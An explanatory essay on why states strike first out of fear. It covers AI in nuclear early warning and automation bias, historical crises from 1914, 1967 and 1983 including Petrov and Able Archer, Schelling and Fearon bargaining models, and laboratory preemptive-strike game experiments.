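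The second look helps much less if both sensors can make the same mistake for the same reason. This is one concern about using AI to merge many sources into a single picture. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warned that such a picture could give leaders false confidence. They might think several sources confirm an attack when one faulty source has shaped the whole display.

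Having a person review the alarm is not always an independent check either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz (2026) discusses *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. He describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a computer aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse. They missed events when it gave no prompt, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully accurate indicators contradicted it. The best-known person to resist this tendency is the officer who rejected a computer's warning in the 1983 war scare.

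### Would AI make a nuclear crisis more dangerous?

Those who expect machine speed to cause escalation worry both that a computer could launch missiles on its own and that a war could begin without any machine initiating it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how the second kind of war could grow out of interactions between automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, point out that even systems with a nearly perfect record may fail in rare but important cases. They expect more combat between machines, like that already seen in Ukraine, and argue that shorter decision times and weaker human control would make deterrence less stable.

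Horowitz explains that automated conventional warfare can also affect nuclear planning, because governments may fear losing a fast war before they have time to think about their nuclear options. They might then plan to launch on warning, or authorise local commanders in advance to launch. Both would reduce the chance of catching a false alarm. AI could also help an attacker find land-based missile launchers and submarines, which would raise *h* by making retaliation less secure.

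Early warning is a hard task for machine learning. Developers have no large record of real nuclear attacks to train a program on, so they would have to rely on simulations. A program that performs perfectly in simulations might still misclassify an unusual launch, and an adversary might feed it false data.

Others expect AI to improve warning. If a program detects a launch sooner, leaders have more time to check it before the missile arrives. Automation might also prevent mistakes by tired, angry or badly trained people. Horowitz adds that militaries want reliable weapons, test them heavily and dislike giving up control. He also doubts that AI will soon make retaliatory forces vulnerable. A mobile launcher may have moved by the time an attacker has found it and sent a missile, and tracking submarines across an ocean would require better batteries and far more sensors as well as better software.

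Several recent assessments accept parts of both arguments. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says that AI improves strategic warning but also brings new vulnerabilities that could cause inadvertent escalation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers it somewhat likely that AI's effects on smaller conflicts will make war between great powers more probable. It adds that AI tools for early warning and communication could offset or even reverse the decline in the ability to calm a crisis, if governments deploy them in time.

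Horowitz tries to settle the dispute by arguing that states confident in their ability to retaliate will be less willing to take risks with AI. In Schelling's terms, a country that can absorb a surprise attack and still strike back loses little by missing a warning, so it can make its warning system cautious about raising alarms and leave time for a human check. But one that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to automate. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons may reflect its weakness in conventional forces.

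He also expects the danger to change with experience. Automation bias is most likely early on, when users may trust AI too much. After some failures, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. Their expectations are likely to match what it can do only later. He acknowledges that a little excess distrust might be useful in missile warning, and that there is still almost no direct evidence about AI in nuclear forces.

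The argument about confidence is persuasive but not very reassuring, because the states with the strongest reason to automate are those whose forces are easiest for an opponent to destroy. If such a state makes its alarm more sensitive, its stronger opponent also has more to fear, however confident that opponent is that it could retaliate. Confidence may also fall if AI improves surveillance faster than Horowitz expects.

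Whether better warning gives governments more time to check an alarm depends on how they use the improvement. In the radar example, the owner of a better system used it to catch more attacks and ended up with more false alarms. Similarly, a government could use an extra five minutes to check a warning, or it could wait five minutes longer for a political decision and leave no more time for checking than before. Better warning is most likely to add time for checking where retaliation is already secure, because a government that can wait has the least reason to use the improvement to make its system more sensitive.

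### Why a state might automate retaliation

Speed is only one reason to delegate a launch. The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a system that used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision.

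Such a system could make a first strike less tempting on both sides. Leaders who expect retaliation even after their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and their opponent has less hope of escaping punishment. Waiting for an explosion also rules out many errors that affect radar and satellites. But any remaining fault could have irreversible results. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, though it also says delegation could lead to more rational decisions.

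Automation might also help a state make threats, because a machine will carry out the threat unless its designers program it not to. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and one of several threats warning NATO to stay out. All three studies produced some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or effective than explicit threats under human control, although the results were inconsistent. Members of the public also thought automation made accidental use more likely, but the politicians did not. The threats were hypothetical, so the results are weak evidence of how a government would behave in a real crisis, but they suggest that a state could have a reason to advertise a higher chance of accidental war.

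### How much authority machines have now

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records commitments by the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. In May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed that a human would remain "in the loop" for informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

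Under the Pentagon's definition, a human "in the loop" must select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated attack but does not have to approve it. Other governments use different wording, and Russia objects to including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it says international law does not clearly define them. The major nuclear powers have not agreed on common definitions and are not holding talks on how to enforce human control.

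These promises also rule out less than they seem to, because a president who approves a launch is in the loop even if an AI system has produced the warning, summarised the evidence and left only minutes to decide. The Arms Control Association therefore calls the principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but far from sufficient. In the second-sensor example, human approval adds no protection against a false alarm unless the person has the time and independent evidence to reject it.

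Militaries are giving machines more authority outside the nuclear field. Activists say forces have already used drones that can strike targets independently in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026) describes in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* as the American military's twelfth combatant command. An internal memo issued two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. There is still no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

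On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting possible rules on autonomous weapons, with a 2028 deadline. Governments did not commit to making the rules binding. Seven countries had proposed formal negotiations, but Russia blocked them, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks take place under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

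Any such rules would face the same difficulty as Schelling's bargain over alarm settings, because outsiders cannot directly see how much autonomy a weapon has. Horowitz proposes a more modest agreement, modelled on the Cold War arrangement between the American and Soviet navies for preventing incidents at sea. Countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that others would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. He expects this to work best in peacetime. In a crisis, a country whose drones had attacked by mistake would find it hard to convince its opponent that the software was at fault, because a country that had attacked on purpose would have reason to make the same claim.

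## Wars and war scares: 1914, 1967 and 1983

Governments have rarely started a war out of fear that the other side was about to, though they have had many chances. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (1995) examined the 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980 and classified only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the near future. This excluded wars that began from ambition or from worry about the balance of power in ten years' time.

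Even this short list is disputed. Richard Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, thinks that only the 1967 attack was clearly right. China feared that American troops would cross its border, but Betts considers it almost certain that they would have stopped there. Schelling was puzzled that China sent its troops into North Korea secretly and attacked by surprise. This gained China a large tactical advantage but gave up any chance of deterring the advance, whereas an early and conspicuous move into North Korea might have persuaded the advancing army to halt.

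### A larger count

Dan Lindley's *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) reached a much higher figure by counting preemptive and preventive wars together. Lindley used standard databases covering 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997. They record which side attacked first and which side was "revisionist", meaning it wanted to overturn the status quo. He reasoned that a state content with the status quo would seldom attack except out of fear.

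| Attacker | Target | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Content | 53 | No |
| Content | Revisionist | 15 | Almost certainly |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Content | Content | 2 | Probably |

This puts the share between 19 and 33 per cent. To narrow the range, Lindley compared the two sides' strength. The 15 content states that attacked revisionists held 45 per cent of the combined power on average, while revisionists attacking content states held 70 per cent. Adding the 11 doubtful wars to the 15 raised the average only to 48 per cent, so he estimated that about eight of the 11 belonged with the 15. That makes 23 wars, or 29 per cent.

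The method has some odd results. It classifies the American war in Vietnam as preemptive or preventive and, under one database's rules, counts Poland as having started the Second World War. Lindley left these cases as they were because he expected the errors to fall in both directions and did not want to appear to adjust the data to suit himself. His rule also excludes any ambitious state that attacked a content one out of fear.

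Lindley could not separate preemption from prevention, because the databases do not record how soon an attacker expected to be attacked. If Reiter's three wars were the only preemptive ones, prevention would account for at least 20 of Lindley's 23. Levy adds that a state with a preventive motive may try to provoke its enemy into moving first, so that the enemy gets the blame. Such a war can look like self-defence in databases and newspapers.

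Both counts leave out crises that ended peacefully, so neither gives the chance that a frightened government will attack.

### Why leaders hold back

Reiter's explanation is partly political. Leaders know that a government that fires first may lose foreign support and public sympathy. On October 6, 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had good intelligence that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Her chief of staff wanted to strike their forces first, but she refused, largely because she thought Israel would need American help and might not get it if it had started the war.

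In Schelling's table, a political penalty of 0.2 for attacking first raises the tipping point from 50 to 70 per cent. If the penalty is larger than the first-strike advantage, a side should not strike first even when it is certain of being attacked. Meir seems to have judged that the penalty was larger.

Leaders may also have moral objections to starting wars. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a strong American aversion to doing so is probably the main reason the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to wage a preventive war.

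Betts emphasises that governments can often see an opponent mobilising but can rarely tell whether it is preparing to attack or taking precautions because it is frightened too. Because starting a war is certain to do harm and the enemy may never attack, he puts the burden of proof on those who want to strike. In the global games described earlier, small uncertainties have the opposite effect, spreading fear until both sides attack, but only when *h* is above 0.5. If surprise is worth less than that, or the political damage from striking first cancels much of its value, uncertainty is a reason to wait.

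### When a peaceful bargain exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon analyzes war as a bargaining problem. War destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be some settlement both prefer to fighting. Fearon asks how large a first-strike advantage must be to rule out every such settlement.

Suppose two equal states are dividing a territory worth 1. Whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.6, and the other side wins with probability 0.4. Each side loses 0.15 by fighting, whoever wins.

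1. A side that attacks first can expect 0.6 − 0.15, or 0.45. It will keep the peace only if its share of the territory is worth at least that much.
2. The same is true of the other side. Any division between 45–55 and 55–45 is therefore safe from attack.
3. Without a first-strike advantage, each side would win half the time and could expect 0.35 from war. Any division between 35–65 and 65–35 would be safe.

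The advantage of striking first cuts the range of safe settlements from 30 percentage points to 10. A peaceful bargain exists if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by less than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the gain is 0.2 and the combined costs are 0.3. If war cost each side only 0.08, attacking first would be worth 0.52 to each, and no division could give both that much.

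When the condition fails, both sides would still prefer some settlements to war, since they cannot both attack first. But neither can stop the other from breaking a settlement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back.

Fearon's example translates into Schelling's table. With an even division, peace is worth 0.5 to each side, striking first 0.45, a simultaneous attack 0.35 and being struck first 0.25. On Schelling's scale, where peace is 1 and simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack is worth two thirds to the attacker and minus two thirds to the victim, so *h* is two thirds and the tipping point is one third. Between equal sides with an even division, *h* is the gain in winning chances divided by the combined costs, or 0.2 ÷ 0.3.

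Fearon's condition then amounts to requiring *h* to be below 1, which Schelling assumed from the start. Peace is possible under this condition, but a side in this example should still attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above one third. Fearon does not find this worrying. He thinks that two states that both want peace and need only coordinate should be able to solve the problem by talking, and that it is far-fetched to expect them to fail. This dismisses the problem too quickly because, as Aumann points out, a side planning a surprise attack would also promise peace.

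He is more persuasive on why first-strike advantages alone seldom cause wars. Military technology changes slowly, so if it made peace impossible, the two sides should have been fighting already. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to make other problems worse. A range of 10 points leaves little room for error when the issue is hard to divide or each side is bluffing about its strength.

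Over the longer historical record, European wars were less frequent when attack seems to have had the advantage, which is also the opposite of what one might expect. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, judged the advantage from the wars themselves. Those between 1648 and 1789 tended to be long contests of attrition, which suggests that defence was strong. The less frequent wars between 1815 and 1914 tended to be short and decisive, which suggests that attack was strong. Fearon argues that decisive warfare made losing more dangerous. Rulers after Napoleon risked their thrones, while earlier princes fighting over border fortresses had risked a province. This is only indirect evidence about preemption, because many other things changed over those centuries and an advantage in attacking is not the same as an advantage in surprise.

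### The option of backing down

Powell objects that a frightened government in a crisis can often give way on the issue in dispute, rather than strike first or be struck. Striking first may be better than being struck, but the government also has to compare it with giving way.

In the example above, with *h* at two thirds, a government that thinks there is an even chance of being attacked can expect an average payoff of 0.33 from attacking and 0.17 from holding. If these are its only options, it attacks. If it can also end the crisis by accepting terms worth 0.4, it should do that instead. Its opponent can work this out, and so has less reason to fear a desperate attack. In an extension to more than two nuclear powers, a crisis is certain to be stable if each power would strike only when it thought the probability of war was above (*M* − 1) ÷ *M*, where *M* is the number of powers. This threshold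 is one half for two powers and two thirds for three.

The argument holds only if a leader has time to concede and the opponent stops once it gets what it asked for. A leader who has been told that missiles will land in ten minutes has no terms to accept. Backing down also can't prevent an attack caused by a technical fault or launched by an enemy who wants the government gone.

### 1914: mobilisation timetables

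In 1914 most of Europe's soldiers were reservists living at home. Calling them up and moving them to the frontier by rail took about two weeks in Germany and much longer in Russia, and a country that started late risked facing a complete army with only half of its own assembled. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then send its troops east before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian mobilisation left Germany less time. Russia could mobilise and then wait behind its own border, but Germany's plan led straight from mobilisation to an invasion of Belgium.

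Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, a month after the assassination of its archduke. The Tsar approved general mobilisation on July 29, cancelled it that night after a message from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day. Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilising, then declared war on Russia on August 1 and on France two days later.

Betts regards the 1914 crisis as the clearest warning about preemption, because once one power began to mobilise, the others thought they had to follow. On this reading, the governments entered the war unintentionally, and better mobilisation timetables might have prevented it. Fear of imminent attack would then have been a necessary cause of the war, at least in the last days of July.

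There are good reasons to doubt that fear of a surprise attack drove Germany to war in 1914. German leaders believed that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat and that Austria-Hungary, their only major ally, was weakening, which gave them a motive for preventive war. They were wrong about how fast Russia was growing, but they acted on that belief. Levy points out that they wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted that Russia mobilise first. A government that feared a surprise attack above all would hardly have waited for its enemy to mobilise.

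The waiting makes political sense. Fearon writes that Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, worried that looking like the aggressor would cost him the Social Democrats' support and turn British opinion against Germany. According to Fearon, the military advantage of striking first became a concern only late in the crisis, and these political disadvantages weighed against it to the end.

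He puts more weight on bluffing. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because Russia would have said the same if it were unwilling to fight. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Bethmann hid how strongly Germany was backing Austria, so the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a firm warning until July 29, by which time it was difficult for anyone to back off.

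Historians also disagree about whether the timetables took control away from the politicians. Marc Trachtenberg's *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* argues that leaders chose mobilisation knowing what it would lead to. H-Diplo|RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023) treats the article as a pathbreaking challenge to how strategists think about crises. Another school, following the historian Fritz Fischer, holds that Germany wanted the war.

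The evidence for a preemptive motive in 1914 is strongest for Russia. On July 30, its foreign minister persuaded the Tsar that war had become unavoidable and that delay would leave the army unprepared. But this fear led Russia to mobilise, not to attack. Fear of an imminent attack was probably not necessary for Germany to go to war. Even if Germany had been certain that Russia would not attack that summer, it would still have worried about how strong Russia would be by 1917.

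### 1967: Israel's strike on Egypt

The 1967 crisis began in mid-May, when the Soviet Union gave Egypt a false warning that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into the Sinai desert, told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel mobilised its reserves. On the morning of June 5 its air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground within a few hours.

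Betts gives two reasons why Israel could not simply wait. Its territory was so narrow that an Arab offensive might have cut it into pieces. It also relied on reservists who had left their civilian jobs, so prolonged full mobilisation would have wrecked the economy.

The cost of staying mobilised lowers the tipping point even if the enemy does nothing new. Suppose an armed standoff is worth only 0.8 to Israel, compared with 1 for ordinary peace, and *h* is 0.5. The tipping point then falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. If the standoff were worth 0.6, it would fall to about 17 per cent. The long wait could therefore have given Israel a reason to attack even if the danger it had been tolerating had not grown.

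Whether Egypt was about to attack is still disputed. American intelligence saw no sign that it was, and President Lyndon Johnson told Israel's foreign minister in late May that Israel would win easily even if Egypt struck first. Yitzhak Rabin, then the Israeli chief of staff, later said he did not believe Nasser had wanted war. Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet just before Israel attacked, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployment had not proved Nasser was about to strike, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

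The historian Michael Oren describes an Egyptian plan for an offensive in late May 1967, which Nasser called off after the superpowers intervened. Israeli leaders had no assurance that he would call off another. Arab governments were also calling for Israel's destruction, and Jordan signed a military pact with Egypt on May 30.

Israel's 1967 strike fits Reiter's definition of preemption if the attacker only has to expect an attack, but less well if an attack must really have been on its way. Israel apparently would not have struck without fearing some attack, since it had lived with the same neighbours for a decade and struck only after Egypt's army arrived on its border. It is less certain that Israel had to expect an attack within days, because it would also have had a motive to reopen the straits and restore its ability to deter Egypt.

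By Egyptian accounts, Nasser told his commanders on June 2, 1967, to expect an Israeli attack within days. His air force commander wanted to strike first. Nasser refused because he feared that it would bring the United States into the war and because he expected Egypt to survive the first blow, though he badly underestimated *h*. Like Meir six years later, he thought an attack was coming but chose not to strike first.

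### Attacks called preemptive in 2025 and 2026

Governments now use the word "preempt" freely. After striking Pakistan on May 7, 2025, India said it had acted to deter and preempt further terrorist attacks, which its intelligence suggested were coming. If the intelligence was right, the word fits the threat from the militant groups, but it does not describe fear of an attack by Pakistan's army. The strikes were also retaliation for the killing of 26 people in Kashmir two weeks earlier.

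Israel's attack on Iran on June 13, 2025 was preventive, much like its 1981 strike on the Iraqi reactor, although the defence minister, Israel Katz, called it preemptive. The main justification was that Iran could soon build nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and even on Israel's account the danger lay in what Iran might do once it had them.

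Katz used the same word when Israel and the United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave a reason closer to real preemption. He said Washington knew Israel was going to attack, expected Iran to respond by hitting American forces, and struck first to reduce American casualties. The imminent Iranian attack he described would have been a response to Israel's, so restraining Israel might also have removed the danger. President Donald Trump then gave a different account, saying he believed Iran had been about to attack first.

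A government gains something by choosing this word, since international law is far more tolerant of preemption than of prevention.

### 1983: Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered the KGB and Soviet military intelligence to work together to look for signs of these preparations. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

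Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published many of the KGB's instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. A directive of February 1983 gave the London office 20 indicators to watch, including lights burning late in government buildings, unusual activity at blood donation centres, and contacts between the government and church leaders or bankers. Headquarters asked about the price paid to blood donors, apparently unaware that British donors are unpaid. A later list had 292 indicators.

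Most of these signs have innocent explanations. If each of 20 signs has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, at least one will appear in 88 per cent of fortnights, and an average of two will appear per fortnight. A longer list produces more alarms unless someone also counts the signs that are missing.

Officers' reporting made this worse. According to Gordievsky, they had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, and few wanted to tell headquarters that its main worry was unfounded. Their reports alarmed headquarters, which then demanded more.

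Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose each of the 20 signs has a 50 per cent chance of appearing if an attack is real and a 10 per cent chance in peacetime, and that the signs are independent. An officer sees only two of them. If the officer accurately reports those two but doesn't mention the other 18, an analyst who draws no inference from the omission will multiply the odds of an attack by 25. If the officer also accurately reports that the other 18 are absent, the analyst should instead divide the original odds by more than 1,500.

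RYAN also used a computer model, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in its 1990 review of the war scare, declassified in 2015. The model combined some 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data into a score for Soviet power, with the United States fixed at 100. A score of 60 counted as safe, while a score below 40 meant the Soviet Union was dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

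The KGB judged the risk of a surprise attack with a model that scored relative strength, which is the concern behind preventive war. This method works only if a country with a large enough advantage can be expected to attack. The United States had not done so in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The model looked like a calculation but assumed the worst about American intentions, and evidence of peaceful intentions could not have raised the score much.

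### The Petrov false alarm

Tensions between the United States and the Soviet Union were high by the autumn of 1983. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Ground radar, which could not have detected the missiles until some minutes later, never picked anything up. Investigators concluded that the satellite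 had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhausts.

Petrov later said that he had been only about 50 per cent sure, which is the tipping point in Schelling's table. It helped that he knew what a real first strike ought to look like, which was not in the computer's data. An officer who followed maximin would have reported an attack.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and it is hard to know what would have happened if he had reported the warning as real. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would have decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system. That may be true of the official procedure, but it is less reassuring about how leaders who already expected an attack would have used the few minutes before radar could confirm or contradict the warning.

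### Able Archer and how near war was

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for ordering a nuclear attack. Soviet war plans assumed that a real attack might begin under cover of an exercise. According to Gordievsky, during the exercise KGB headquarters sent a message that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland put nuclear-capable aircraft on alert, and some crews loaded bombs.

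Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level. In Schelling's warning model, fear stops growing if one side does not react, however strongly the other does. The advisory board praised the decision but thought it was based on instinct, because Perroots did not know how frightened the Soviet side might be. It concluded that the United States could have put relations on a hair trigger without realising it.

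Others think the danger has been greatly exaggerated. In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent and that much of their alarm was propaganda against the new missiles. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses Eastern bloc archives to argue that Soviet and allied intelligence followed the Able Archer exercise closely and did not mistake it for an attack. The historian Mark Kramer found no sign that the Politburo discussed it at the time. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then a senior officer on the Soviet general staff, later said he did not remember it.

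The two sides are partly arguing about different thresholds. A country needs much less fear to load bombs onto aircraft than to use them, just as it will make its radar more sensitive at a level of danger that would never justify an attack. There is good evidence that Soviet commanders passed the lower threshold, but nobody has produced comparable evidence that the leadership came close to the higher one. The sceptics seem right that the Soviet Union was not about to launch. But the alert would have been dangerous if the Americans had responded with one of their own, and their procedures did not rule this out.

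A week after the exercise, President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow. Soviet leaders had little reason to believe him, and RYAN continued until 1991.

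## Laboratory games in which people can strike first

Several teams have used games with volunteers and small sums of money to test whether people with no reason to hurt each other will attack out of fear. In a game, experimenters can disarm one side and see whether the other still attacks, which nobody can do with a historical crisis like that of 1967.

### A button that only protects

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced the Preemptive Strike Game. Two strangers at separate computers play once, starting with 1,500 yen each. Each can press a button at any time within one minute. If neither presses it, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike. Attacking never makes a player richer, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to press the button except to stop the other player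 from pressing it first.

In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up by the same three researchers, about half the players attacked when both players in a pair could press the button. When only one player could press it, and so was safe from attack, just one of 26 did. Fear could motivate attacks only in the first condition, but spite should have produced them in both, since a player could always pay 100 yen to finish 900 yen ahead of a stranger.

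With a sample of only 26 people, the true rate of spiteful attacks could be as high as 20 per cent, but the follow-up makes that unlikely. It used smaller stakes, with 1,000 yen for each player and a loss of 500 for the victim, and the instructions avoided words like "attack" and "opponent". Of 176 students at Hokkaido University, 34 (19 per cent) attacked. Afterwards only five of the 176, all of them attackers, said they would be happier with a successful attack than with mutual restraint. Of the other attackers, 17 said they would have preferred restraint and 12 were indifferent. Attackers also reported more worry beforehand that the other player would be faster, averaging 5.5 on a seven-point scale against 3.7 for those who held back.

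People may give flattering reasons for their actions, so a behavioural test of motive is more convincing than their own explanations. In *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) let attackers exchange their red button for a blue one, which cost both players the same small amount and ruined neither. A player who attacked out of fear could switch and still be safe, while one who attacked out of spite would keep the red button. From this and other measures, the researchers concluded that the attacks were mainly defensive.

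### Strangers, foreigners and groups

Players attacked members of their own group about as often as outsiders, contrary to what Simunovic had expected in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the experiments. In the second 2013 study, which assigned groups arbitrarily, 29 per cent attacked a member of their own group and 32 per cent attacked an outsider, a difference well within chance. The follow-up grouped students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the attack rate was 19.3 per cent against both group members and outsiders. The only large difference in the follow-up was between the sexes, with 30 of the 100 men attacking but only 4 of the 76 women. The 2013 studies had found no significant difference between men and women, and the researchers could only guess at the reason.

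Players' nationalities affect their decisions to attack more than their taste in paintings does. Jing and colleagues had 320 students in the United States, China and Japan play against one another, knowing only the other player's nationality. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked compatriots, and students who saw relations between two countries as competitive attacked more. In a second experiment, 127 American adults first watched CNN interviews about economic ties with China. Favourable interviews led viewers to attack Chinese players less, and unfavourable ones led them to attack more. The payoffs were the same in each case, so the interviews must have changed what viewers expected or felt.

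Teams were no less likely than individuals to strike first. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play alone or in teams of three, with five minutes to think or talk first. About 40 per cent of individuals attacked other individuals, and teams attacked other teams at a similar rate. Teams facing a lone individual attacked about twice as often as anyone else, although the researchers had expected people to attack teams most, because groups seem more threatening.

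One explanation they suggest is that the teams expected the individual to attack out of fear, so they attacked first. If so, the teams were mistaken, because individuals facing a team were no more likely to attack than individuals facing each other. The teams' reasoning would be an example of Schelling's burglar argument, and discussion gave them time to reach its second step. But nobody asked the teams what they expected, and a team also had more to lose in total, 1,200 yen against the individual's 400.

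### Attack rates and tipping points

These games can be translated into Schelling's table. Nearly everyone who attacks does so within about a second, so it is reasonable to treat a simultaneous attack as a coin toss over who was faster. In the original game, a simultaneous attack is then worth 950 yen on average, halfway between 1,400 and 500. On Schelling's scale, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.82 and its victim gets −0.82, so the tipping point is 18 per cent.

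| Experiment | Peace / striking first / struck first (yen) | *h* | Tipping point | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first study | 1,500 / 1,400 / 500 | 0.82 | 18% | About 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second study | 1,500 / 1,400 / 500 | 0.82 | 18% | 30% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 / 900 / 500 | 0.67 | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 / 400 / 100 | 0.60 | 40% | About 40% |

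In the first study, opponents attacked half the time, so fear of being attacked was a good reason to attack. Attacking was worth 1,175 yen on average, and holding was worth 1,000. In the 2017 follow-up, fear was not a good reason to attack, because holding was worth about 904 yen and attacking about 861. In the 2016 game, the attack rate was close to the level at which attacking becomes the better choice, so the two choices were worth about the same.

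Schelling's own rule predicts far fewer attacks. If the one spiteful player among the 26 is representative, the chance of an unprovoked attack is about 4 per cent, well below the tipping point of 18 per cent, so two players who trust each other to recognise this should both hold back. But with these payoffs, a player should attack if they suspect that more than about 15 per cent of the others will lose their nerve and strike deliberately, and in the first study roughly half did.

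The global games described earlier err in the opposite direction. They predict that strategic risk will make everyone attack once *h* is above 0.5. It is above 0.5 in every row of the table, yet a majority held in most of these studies. Attacks also did not become steadily rarer as the tipping point rose. The studies differed in their participants and procedures as well as their payoffs, so a fair test would have to vary the victim's loss within a single experiment, as the 2017 paper recommends.

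### Fear over many rounds

Trust cannot develop in a game with only one decision. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, created a first-strike game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player can "deactivate" the other. The attacker gains nothing except safety, because the deactivated player can no longer strike back. The deactivated player also loses everything earned so far and earns much less from then on.

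Four treatments separated spite, fear of another player's spite, and trust. Abbink and de Haan found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. A later paper from Abbink's team reports that up to 80 per cent of participants struck. That figure is much higher than those from the Preemptive Strike Game, but repeated rounds give people more chances to strike. If a player had an 8 per cent chance of striking in each of 20 rounds, the chance of striking at some point would be 81 per cent.

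### Arming before a possible strike

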